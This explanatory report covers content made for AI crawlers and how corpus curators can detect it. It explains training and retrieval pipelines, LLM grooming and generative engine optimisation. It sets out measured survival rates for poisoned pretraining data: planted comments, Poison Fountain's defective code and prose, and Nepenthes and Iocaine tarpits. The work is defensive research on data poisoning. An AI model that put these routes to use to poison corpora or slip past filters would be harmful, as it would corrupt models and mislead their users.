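# Content manufactured for machines to ingest, and how corpus curators can detect it

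## How web text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Many products built on these models also search the web while they answer a question. A page can therefore affect what a chatbot tells people even if no person ever opens it. With this in mind, some publishers put out pages, papers and links chiefly so that crawlers, indexes and models will take them in. We call this material manufactured content.

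Curators are responsible for keeping manufactured content out of a corpus, the collection of text on which a model trains or from which a search system draws. A curator is whoever decides what enters the corpus and how much weight it gets. Scholarly publishing has fought a similar problem for decades, against journals that trade citations and businesses that mass-produce fake research articles, and curators may be able to borrow some of its methods. Any defence has to start from how web text reaches a model, which is easiest to see with a single page.

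Suppose a small gardening site publishes a 600-word article on getting clover out of a lawn. The page also contains a menu, a cookie notice and a column of links. It can reach a model through training or retrieval. For training, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) fetches the page's HTML. Other software extracts the article, tests its language, form and quality, and discards it if it duplicates something else. If the article passes, it joins billions of others in a corpus, and training on that corpus adjusts the model's internal numbers a little for every passage. Retrieval doesn't require training on the page. When someone asks a chatbot about clover, a search index returns the page, and the model writes its answer with the page's text attached to the question.

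### Common Crawl

On the training route, the crawler may well be CCBot, which belongs to the nonprofit Common Crawl. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give web-scale data to researchers without their own crawling equipment. Its archive is free, and it publishes a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes uncompressed.

Common Crawl's monthly archive is a large sample of the web but far from all of it. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's pages came from 40.2 million hosts, and about a third of the addresses were new to the archive. Its crawler, CCBot, ranks candidate addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the well-connected core of the web, so a gardening site with some inbound links is more likely to be crawled than an isolated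 one. CCBot also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, documented that a rising share of publishers use this file to keep AI crawlers out.

Many language models depend on this archive for training text. Filtered Common Crawl data made up more than 80% of the training tokens of OpenAI's GPT-3 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive.

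Developers filter because the raw text is poor. Google researchers found in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) that the archive's extracted text was largely gibberish and boilerplate such as menus and error messages. They made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), about 750 gigabytes of text, from a single monthly crawl. Later corpora draw on many crawls. Three are unusually well documented: FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face; DCLM, from a large group of universities and companies; and Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models.

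| Corpus | Crawls used | How it selects for quality | How it removes duplicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | April 2019 | Rules about lines, length and forbidden words | Drops repeated three-sentence passages | About 750 GB of text |
| FineWeb (2024) | 96 crawls | Rules tuned by training small test models | Near-duplicate matching within each crawl | 15 trillion tokens |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | All crawls before 2023 | Rules, then a classifier that keeps the top 10% | Near-duplicate matching | 3.8 trillion tokens |
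| Dolma 3, web part (2025) | 104 crawls to the end of 2024 | Rules, then a classifier that sorts text into 20 tiers | Exact copies, near-duplicates, repeated passages | 4.5 trillion tokens in the final mix |

### Inside a curation pipeline

A curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns a crawl into a corpus, begins by extracting the text from each page. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of every page, but it keeps many menus and much boilerplate, and for the clover page it might well include the cookie notice. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, compared this version with the output of two dedicated extractors that work from the raw HTML. The researchers trained otherwise identical models on each version and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing earns zero. The model trained on the ready-made text scored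 20.7, and those trained on the extractors' output scored 24.1 and 24.5, a big gain for a step that only removes menus and boilerplate.

A language filter comes early too. FineWeb uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a text is English, and keeps texts that score at least 0.65. About 40% of documents pass, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a sister corpus that starts from the other 60%. C4 used a threshold of 0.99. The same advice about clover, written in Polish, would fail both tests and would have to be included in a multilingual corpus instead.

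**Rule-based filters** remove text using simple checks, such as word counts. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the main rules behind C4. They drop lines that do not end in a full stop or similar mark, lines of fewer than three words, documents of fewer than five sentences, and documents containing a word from a list of obscenities or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". C4 also excludes every page containing a curly bracket, which must have removed many programming tutorials.

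Such rules take little computation but are imprecise. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's punctuation rule on its own. It improved their test models more than any other single C4 rule but deleted around 30% of the tokens. To find gentler rules, they measured more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse batch of web text, picked thresholds where the two batches differed, and trained models to see which of the 16 resulting rules helped. They kept three, one of which removes a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This rule would remove a fifty-line price list in which five lines (10%) end in a full stop, but keep the clover article, which is written in ordinary sentences.

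**Learned quality classifiers** work from examples instead of a hand-written rule. Li and colleagues trained a simple program on about 400,000 documents, half chosen as models of good text and half random web pages, to tell the two halves apart by their words and word pairs. The good half came from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM keeps the 10% of documents that most resemble this half. The classifier would probably give a high score to an article explaining why clover thrives in poor soil and a low score to a shop's listing for clover killer, even if the two were equally accurate.

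Hugging Face built a different classifier for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and told it to focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained the classifier, which took much less compute to run than Llama 3, to imitate those grades. They ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

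Li and colleagues also tested a filter that ignores a page's wording. It kept the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a score based on how many other pages link to a page and how well linked those pages are. Models trained on the result scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 with no such filter and 30.2 with the word-based classifier. The experiment measured only benchmark performance, so it doesn't show whether links can help spot manufactured content. But it helps explain why the published pipelines mostly examine the text and take little account of who published it, beyond a blocklist of spam and adult addresses.

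None of these tests checks whether a statement is true. If the clover article recommended ten times the correct dose of weedkiller, every count and every word-pair score would be much the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe the underlying assumption that a document's surface quality, or how well formed it looks to a filter, reflects its content. This assumption is reasonable for most of the web, where careless writing and careless thinking often go together. It is much less safe for text written for models to ingest, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how much of that text passes the filters.

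**Duplicate removal** compares documents with each other. The pipeline for the first version of Dolma removed repeat captures of the same address, which eliminated 53.2% of documents, and then removed identical pages at different addresses. *Dolma* (2024) gives the example of a news article that appears in several online newspapers. Near-duplicates are harder to find. If another site copies the clover article and changes only the name of the town, the two texts no longer match exactly, so a curator needs a measure of overlap that a computer can apply to billions of documents without comparing every pair.

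The usual tool is MinHash. FineWeb's version cuts each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. It then puts the runs through 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run into a number, and keeps the lowest number from each function. Let *s* be the similarity of two documents: the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that occur in either. The useful property of MinHash is that the chance of two documents having the same lowest number under a given function is equal to *s*. Penedo and colleagues split the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group. The probability of that is

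1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9. One changed word in a 600-word article disturbs at most five of its 596 runs, so *s* is about 0.98 and the copy is almost certain to go. A different article with the same advice in other words would share hardly any runs, and both would remain.

Removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls together, the oldest crawls lost as much as 90% of their text. In the 2013 crawl they examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. One likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while junk is often unique. FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can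 appear in it many times.

Dolma 3's developers handle the same problem differently. They remove copies aggressively and then put some repetition back. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules and the language filter cut these to 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted long passages that recur across documents and left 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by classifier score. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. The classifier score therefore affects how often a document is repeated as well as whether it is included, so the model may train on the clover article seven times if it lands in the top tier.

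Web pages make up 76.1% of the Dolma 3 training mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, with small amounts of mathematics and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The mix includes text from about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every eighty in the original crawls, though much of the difference is repeat captures and pages in other languages.

### Retrieval at the moment of a question

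The second route, retrieval-augmented generation, skips nearly all of this. As Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, the system finds web documents that match a user's query, adds them to the prompt, and has the model base its answer on them. A search engine's ranking determines which documents are used. They don't need to have passed a corpus filter, and they may be only hours old.

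A page does not have to match the user's question to be used in the answer. Google describes a technique named query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches of its own. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might also lead the system to search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, who works on Google Search, said in a podcast reported by Search Engine Journal that the system fetches results for each search and combines them into a single answer. A page on clover could therefore enter the answer by ranking well for just one narrow search that the user never sees.

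Site owners can, in principle, treat the two routes separately. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search results, and a site can allow either one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes.

### Why training is harder to undo

If the clover article does recommend a dangerous dose, the problem can be fixed quickly on the retrieval route. The operator of the index can drop the page or the whole site, and the next answer will draw on something else. The site's owner can also change robots.txt, which OpenAI says takes about 24 hours to affect search results.

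On the training route, copies of a page remain at every stage. Common Crawl describes its raw files as immutable once written. FineWeb and similar corpora are separate downloads, which other people have already copied and filtered again. A curator can remove the page from the next edition of a corpus, but that does not change a model already trained on the last one. Training on the article slightly adjusted billions of numbers in the model, and those adjustments are mixed with the adjustments from all the other text, so the article cannot be found and deleted as a document. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a model may therefore go on repeating personal details after the person concerned has taken them off the web.

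Researchers are working on ways to edit particular facts out of a trained model, but the dependable remedy is to train it again without the offending text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that harmful material in a web-scale corpus may require this. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, even with a recipe already worked out on smaller models. No developer will spend that much to remove one bad page. A curator of training data therefore has to catch most problems before training starts, whereas a curator of a search index can fix some of them after the pages are indexed.

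### What outsiders cannot see

Nearly everything above comes from developers who publish their methods, but most companies behind widely used models do not publish theirs. Penedo and colleagues write that curation strategies are often "closely guarded trade secrets" and that some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawls. Li and colleagues found that details of training sets are becoming rarer, even for models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish some information about their training data, but Sadeddine and colleagues report that developers do not usually share the full details.

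The open pipelines therefore stand in for the closed ones, but it is hard to say how well. A large company might well run stricter checks than FineWeb's or keep private lists of sites it distrusts, and it might also crawl parts of the web that Common Crawl never reaches. If the owner of the gardening site finds a visit from GPTBot in the server logs, the owner can conclude that OpenAI has a copy of the clover article, but cannot tell from the logs whether the article then went into a training corpus, or how many times.

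## What counts as content made for machines to ingest

The owner of the gardening site wrote about clover for gardeners, and GPTBot's visit was incidental. Some publishers want the crawler's visit above all. The two differ in purpose, which nobody can observe directly, so a definition that curators can use has to tie purpose to something that leaves traces. A text is manufactured content if it meets three conditions:

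1. Someone produced the text, or placed it where it is, chiefly so that crawlers, indexes or models would take it in.
2. The human readers whom the publisher could expect do not explain how much of the text there is, or the form it takes.
3. The publisher wants to change what someone else's system says, how it ranks its sources, or what it costs to run.

The word "chiefly" is needed because most commercial pages are written partly for search engines. One way to apply it is to ask whether a page would still be published if there were no crawlers. The gardening site's owner would still publish the clover article. The readership condition concerns the amount of content relative to its readers, so a small audience alone doesn't make a page suspect. Twelve readers are enough reason to write a one-page parish newsletter each month, but human readership doesn't explain forty thousand pages about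 clover that are identical except for the town each one names.

Search engines faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defined spamming as deliberate action meant to win a page more relevance or importance than its "true value" justifies. It also mentioned a rival definition, under which any change made to a page solely because search engines exist is spam. A curator applying the first definition must judge what a page is worth, while one applying the second must judge only the purpose of the change. The three conditions above are closer to the second definition, but they add readership so that curators have something to measure.

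### Reader, truth and disclosure

Arguments about this kind of text often conflate three questions: who the intended reader is, whether the text is true, and whether the publisher is open about its purpose. The answers can vary independently. A gardener writing openly for people can publish a weedkiller dose that is wrong by a factor of ten. A manufacturer that posts a file of correct doses for chatbots under its own name is publishing true text for machines and is open about it. If the same manufacturer spreads accurate praise of its product under invented names across forty sites that nobody visits, the text is still true and meant for machines, but its purpose is hidden.

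Whether a text is manufactured content depends only on its intended reader. Truth and disclosure affect what a curator should do with the text, and most curators would be glad to have the file of doses.

### Where the name "LLM grooming" came from

Propaganda written to persuade people can end up in a corpus, but its publisher needs human readers and will usually spend money to attract them. The Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically repost material from Russian state outlets and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages, seems to work differently. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) described sites with no search function, unreliable scrolling, overlapping pictures and very few visitors for their enormous output. The researchers judged that the most likely audience was automated, and they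 named the technique LLM grooming.

The idea of content made for machines is older than the term "LLM grooming". *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a vgel.me essay from when GPT-4 was new, predicted spam "not meant for humans" but aimed at language models. The American Sunlight Project added a political meaning, distinguishing LLM grooming from ordinary search optimisation by its malign intent. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) also separates it from classical data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a dataset that a developer has curated, whereas a groomer floods public sources and waits for developers to draw on them. The term therefore covers only part of manufactured content, because many people write for machines without trying to spread propaganda.

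The network's purpose remains an inference. The American Sunlight Project offered two other explanations that involve human readers. The network might saturate the web so that more people see its claims, or it might repeat them through several outlets because people tend to believe what they have seen before. The researchers thought the network could have all three motives at once.

Some later evidence supports the view that the network's content was meant for machines. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the network's operators acted on it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the network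 is almost certainly intended to shape the responses of certain models.

The main dissenting paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence of grooming in a small-scale analysis. It attributed chatbots' occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are questions that few or no reliable sources address. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also advised against panic, because the most worrying behaviours may not last as developers update their models. Both points concern whether grooming works, but text written for machines to ingest is manufactured content even if it fails to influence them.

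### Close neighbours

Only some search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting a page to rank well, counts as making content for machines. If the gardening site's owner gives the clover article a clearer title, the page still exists for gardeners, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina accepted that some optimisers help everyone in this way. They also described a site called techdictionary.com, which had a few lines of useful definitions and thousands of pages that repeated the same content and linked to dozens of others, probably to raise their rank. A major search engine returned one of its pages as the second result for "Kaiser pharmacy". The site would count because writing for human readers doesn't explain thousands of copies.

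AI-written pages made for advertising money often do not count as manufactured content. If someone has a model write ten thousand recipes and sells adverts beside them, the site earns money only if people visit, so the pages exist to attract people, however poor the recipes are. Google does not treat AI authorship as an offence in itself either. Its rule against scaled content abuse covers content mass-produced primarily to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". The recipe site would count as manufactured content if most of its pages existed only to raise the ranking of a few others.

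AI laboratories write a great deal of text for their own models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated nearly 15 million documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices and added some of them to the training data of models they built for the experiment. Anthropic has trained models on machine-written stories about AIs behaving admirably. No person needs to read any of this text, but the definition excludes it because the developer is changing its own system and knows what it has put in. The definition covers only text meant for someone else's model.

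Honest documentation for machines is the hardest related category to separate. A software company may publish a reference page for every function, in plain text that coding assistants parse easily. Programmers usually consult the same pages, and their needs explain why there are so many. If the company also publishes a file that only machines will read, so that assistants describe its software correctly, that file meets all three conditions. But it is accurate and openly labelled, so a curator would be wrong to remove it. Meeting the definition is only a reason to examine a source more closely.

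### Hard cases

**State media.** Text from Chinese state newspapers isn't manufactured content, because the newspapers are older than language models and their editors write for citizens and officials. Much of it still reaches models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared state-coordinated media with CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Its experiments indicate that such text shifts a model's answers. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect this is a by-product of training and not a direct effort at manipulation, but worry that states might exploit the route later.

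Where an article is published can affect whether it counts as made for machines. An article on the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, is ordinary state media, but an unaltered copy on a Pravda site that almost nobody visits is probably manufactured content.

**Crawler tarpits.** A tarpit is software that answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues say it aims to use up the crawler's time and bandwidth. The definition mentions running costs to cover cases like this. Web spam also makes every search more expensive by enlarging the index, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted, but for spammers that is a side effect. Data-poisoning services go further than tarpits by giving the crawler text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors.

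Both are manufactured content, which may seem unfair to the people who run them. Many of these people object to companies scraping their work without permission, and they may have a good case. The curator has the same problem whoever is right, because the pages are useless or harmful as training text.

**Paid press releases** have to be judged case by case. A company that pays a wire service to send product news to reporters is writing for people, and a few dozen reporters are enough of an audience to justify one release. Accordingly, Google's policy on site reputation doesn't cover press release services. Its link spam policy does cover releases that companies distribute across other sites with links worded to raise a page's rank. The useful test is whether the company would still pay for the copies if no reporter opened them.

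Some marketing is written for chatbots to quote, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). According to The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*, companies are trying to influence chatbots by supplying them with large amounts of specific information. PPC Land's *How brands manipulate ChatGPT to dominate AI search results* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that a growing number of businesses pay substantial sums for such influence. Some practitioners are open about it. Phan Nay (2026), in *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots*, describes Edward Sturm, a self-styled "white hat" consultant who chronicles how businesses get AI tools to promote their products.

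Shopify, which sells software for online shops, published at least 60 ranked lists on its corporate blog that named Shopify the top e-commerce platform, according to an Atlantic report cited by the marketing agency Truelogic. ChatGPT cited the lists when it recommended platforms to users. Some shopkeepers do read such lists, and one or two would be ordinary marketing, but 60 with the same winner are harder to explain as writing for human readers. They probably count as content made for machines, though the blog's traffic figures could change that judgement.

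A visitor to the blog can see that Shopify wrote the list, but someone who gets the recommendation from a chatbot may not. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that optimised material reaches users as "evidence and model reasoning rather than labeled advertising".

Authorities have responded to different parts of the problem. In March, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that companies could pay to make almost any product appear prominently in major models' answers. In December, the newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026) reported that a company had been fined for falsely promoting its clients by "feeding AI false information", an offence that depends on the information being false. China also has voluntary GEO standards. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, explains that they cover manipulation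 but also visibility metrics, contracts and pricing, which have more to do with how agencies treat their clients.

Google defines spam by its purpose. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its existing spam policies cover AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those answers, whether or not the content is false.

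**Stories that set models a good example.** Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, proposed publishing enough stories about well-behaved AI to outweigh the many in which AI betrays humanity. Silverbook guessed that a training set contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, 700 million in which it misbehaves and 300 million in which it behaves well. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so 3,000 novels would double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI for about $7,000.

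Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* announced 5,000 novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. A $5,000 grant helped pay for the work. The follow-up, *Special Persona Training*, added 40,000 short stories and suggested that they were "far too repetitive for human enjoyment" yet not repetitive enough for ideal training.

These stories meet all three conditions, though the motive was benevolent and nobody hid the purpose. They might do some good. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, the share of test questions on which their model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. Silverbook released the stories as labelled datasets, which matters to curators because they can choose whether to use them. They would not have that choice if someone scattered the same stories across thousands of sites under invented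 names.

Writing for AI readers doesn't always produce manufactured content. A popular blogger might address an essay to future models, as Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* discusses, but the blog's ordinary subscribers would be reason enough to publish a single essay.

### Two identical pages

In several of these cases the same words count as manufactured content in one place and not in another. This has a consequence for detection, which is easiest to see with two pages whose text is identical letter for letter. A gardening club posts one of them for its members. Someone else posts the other on one of several thousand sites set up for crawlers. The argument that no text-only test can separate them goes as follows:

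1. A text-only test takes the words of a page as its input and uses nothing else.
2. Given the same input, the test returns the same score, or the same odds if it has a random element.
3. The two pages have the same words, so the test treats them alike.
4. The club's page is not manufactured content, and the other page is.
5. The test is therefore wrong about one of them.

The first two premises only define a text-only test. A critic could deny the fourth by defining manufactured content through its wording, but would then have to count the club's page as manufactured or the copy as not manufactured. The third premise requires that such pairs exist in practice, and they do. The American Sunlight Project found that the Pravda network's pages repeat content, often verbatim, from sources that include RT and the news agency TASS.

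More computing power or a better classifier would not help distinguish pages by their text when the text is identical. Suppose an article from a real newspaper also appears on 49 sites built for crawlers. A test that flags the text is right about those 49 copies but wrong about the newspaper's page, the only one with genuine readers. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this either, because it keeps one of the 50 copies and the text gives no basis for choosing the newspaper's.

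Text can still provide clues when the pages differ. The American Sunlight Project noticed that Pravda sites often spelled BRICS, the group of countries, as "BRIKS", an error produced by automatic translation from Russian. But this kind of clue identifies a careless producer, and a better translation tool would remove it. To tell identical pages apart, a curator has to use evidence from outside the text, such as who published each page, what else they published, how many people read it, and which sites link to it.

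Google's human reviewers already do something similar when they judge whether a third party's page belongs on the site that hosts it. They compare its design and quality with the rest of the site, look at who claims authorship, and check whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. Under Google's policy, none of these factors is necessary or sufficient.

### Should a curator care about intent?

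A serious objection to defining this content by its author's intent is that a curator's job is to build a corpus that makes a model accurate, and an accurate page helps with that whoever it was written for. The manufacturer's file of correct doses is therefore more useful than the sincere gardener's page, which does harm by recommending ten times the correct dose. Intent is also hard to prove, so a curator who guesses at it will sometimes throw out honest publishers' pages.

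The findings on state media strengthen the objection. Text written for Chinese citizens appears to influence models' answers, and even a perfect detector of content made for machines would not flag any of it. If Alyukov and colleagues are right about data voids, intent may matter little even for the Pravda network, because the remedy would be to publish reliable material on the neglected questions.

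Curators can't measure reliability across billions of pages, and the published pipelines don't try, so the objection isn't decisive. Intent is useful because it predicts things about a source that no single page reveals, such as how much it will publish. A publisher who writes for people has little reason to continue without readers, while one who writes for crawlers can continue as long as each new page seems likely to earn more than it costs.

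Intent also predicts coordination, which makes agreement between sources weaker evidence. Suppose ten independent sites each have a 20% chance of making the same mistake about a dose. The chance that all ten make it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so their agreement is strong evidence. If one publisher copies the same page to all ten, the chance is still 20%, and the ten pages provide no more evidence than one. A curator who rated each page's reliability separately would miss this.

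Purpose also predicts what a publisher will do later. The gardener who hears about the overdose will probably correct it. A publisher who posts accurate pages only to get a site into the indexes may post something different next month, and curators who already trust the site may not check it again.

These are mostly arguments from incentives, and the best-documented examples are networks that investigators chose to study because they already looked suspicious. The arguments don't justify judging a source by its intent instead of its reliability, and they don't help with state media, which a curator has to handle as a problem of bias and balance. A curator should check facts that can be checked, such as a weedkiller dose. Signs of intent are most useful for the far larger number of pages that nobody will ever check, where they can help a curator decide which sources to examine first and which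 to give less weight.

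## What corpus filters catch and miss

Curators already discard most of what a crawler collects, including some manufactured content, even though nobody designed a filter for it. Poisoning means placing text in a corpus to change the behaviour of a model trained on it. Research on poisoning usually assumed the text was already in the corpus and ignored the filters it would have had to pass. Work published in 2026 fills part of this gap.

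### A comment's chances of reaching a corpus

Suppose the gardening site lets readers comment, and someone posts forty words under the clover article in praise of one brand of weedkiller. The comment reaches a training corpus only if the page accepts it, the extraction software keeps it, and the filters then pass the page. Graf and colleagues estimate these probabilities one at a time, in an analysis they call HalfLife, and multiply them:

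P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters pass the page)

Each probability applies only to the comments that got through the previous step.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced these comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, working on their own copies of the pages and posting nothing on real sites. They then ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the extracted comments, the English-language filters 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% of the extracted comments survived all the filtering. Duplicate removal made no difference.

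In a crawl of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 have comments, and extraction keeps the planted text on 2,445 of them. The rules then leave 704 of those pages, the language filters 284, and the classifier 134. Planted text therefore has about a 0.13% chance of inclusion if its page is picked at random from the crawl, and about a 4% chance if the page is known to have comments.

A planted comment's survival seems to depend mainly on whether the page around it passes the filters, and most of these losses have nothing to do with the planted text. The language filters, for example, remove a comment on a Polish page because the page is in Polish. The filters score whole documents, and forty words seldom change the score of a long page. On the same pages, 7.2% of the original comments survived filtering, close to the 5.5% survival rate for planted ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite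 planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia, a target of earlier poisoning research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. On the face of it, an inclusion rate of 0.13% means that planted comments could affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes.

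This comparison needs adjusting in both directions. The 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. *Olmo 3* counts 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach that pool, so the commented pages would make up more than 0.13% of the pool. But the estimate assumes that someone adds a comment to every page that has comments, or about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of October 2026's.

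Many of those pages would not accept a planted comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had forms that allowed posting without an account. If those pages survive filtering at the same rate as the others, someone without accounts could reach about 0.03% of crawled pages. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that the archived page doesn't show. A planted comment is also much shorter than the average Wikipedia document in the pool, which has about 550 tokens. The comparison shows that comments are a route worth guarding, but not that they matter more than Wikipedia.

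### Why advertisements fail

Text placed through programmatic advertising never reaches Common Crawl's archive, although anyone who buys space through an automated exchange can put words on thousands of strangers' pages. A site leaves an empty slot and a script in its HTML, and the visitor's browser runs the script to fetch an advert. Common Crawl stores the HTML without running the script. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and that none contained a text advert.

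A crawler that does run scripts hardly changes the result. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most slots filled, but about three quarters of the ad units loaded in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. A few put readable text on the page itself, but about two thirds of it was topic links that Google generates when it has no advert to show, and the rest was stray code. The extraction term in the formula is therefore close to zero, and buying more adverts doesn't help.

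The study excluded sponsored articles and adverts that a site's owner places directly. These can be ordinary text in the HTML, so the result does not apply to them.

### Tools that write whole pages

Zhang and colleagues studied three tools that generate an entire page rather than plant a comment on someone else's: Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Opponents of AI have already deployed all three.

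Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning service that generates a new response to each request, usually text that looks like technical documentation or source code. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the service asks site owners to hide links to its output in their pages, and quoted its stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

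Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits. A pseudonymous coder released Nepenthes, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample text. This produces natural-sounding phrases in meaningless paragraphs. Iocaine's pages contain titles, descriptions and links, but no article. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a local copy of Iocaine, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 to visit when they stopped it at 1,500 requests.

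Three members of the team read 322 of Poison Fountain's documents to check for defects, namely nonexistent or misused functions, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One piece of code had no syntax errors, but two of its branches were swapped, so it failed to record anything when it should have. A fluent baseball report named the Fort Worth Astros, a team that has never existed.

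### Code that passes like real code

For code, the researchers used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming. It removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with too few letters and digits or very long lines. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Among the audited documents, filtering reduced the share with defective code only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

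StarCoder2's developers collected files from code repositories, not web pages, so the test assumes that someone uploads Poison Fountain's output to a repository. At least one tool already automates such uploads.

Code should be the easiest kind of text to check, because a curator can test whether it works. But a simple test, looking up whether the functions a program calls exist, does not distinguish Poison Fountain's code from real code. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's referred to something the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8% of real files. The most common defect was broken logic, and catching it requires running the code or reading it with some understanding of its purpose.

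### Prose that fails for the wrong reason

The results for prose vary much more. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines from their published descriptions. They ran about 2,000 documents of most kinds through each pipeline, but only 968 from Poison Fountain. The table gives the share of documents that survived.

| Text tested | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
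| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Nepenthes pages based on web text | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
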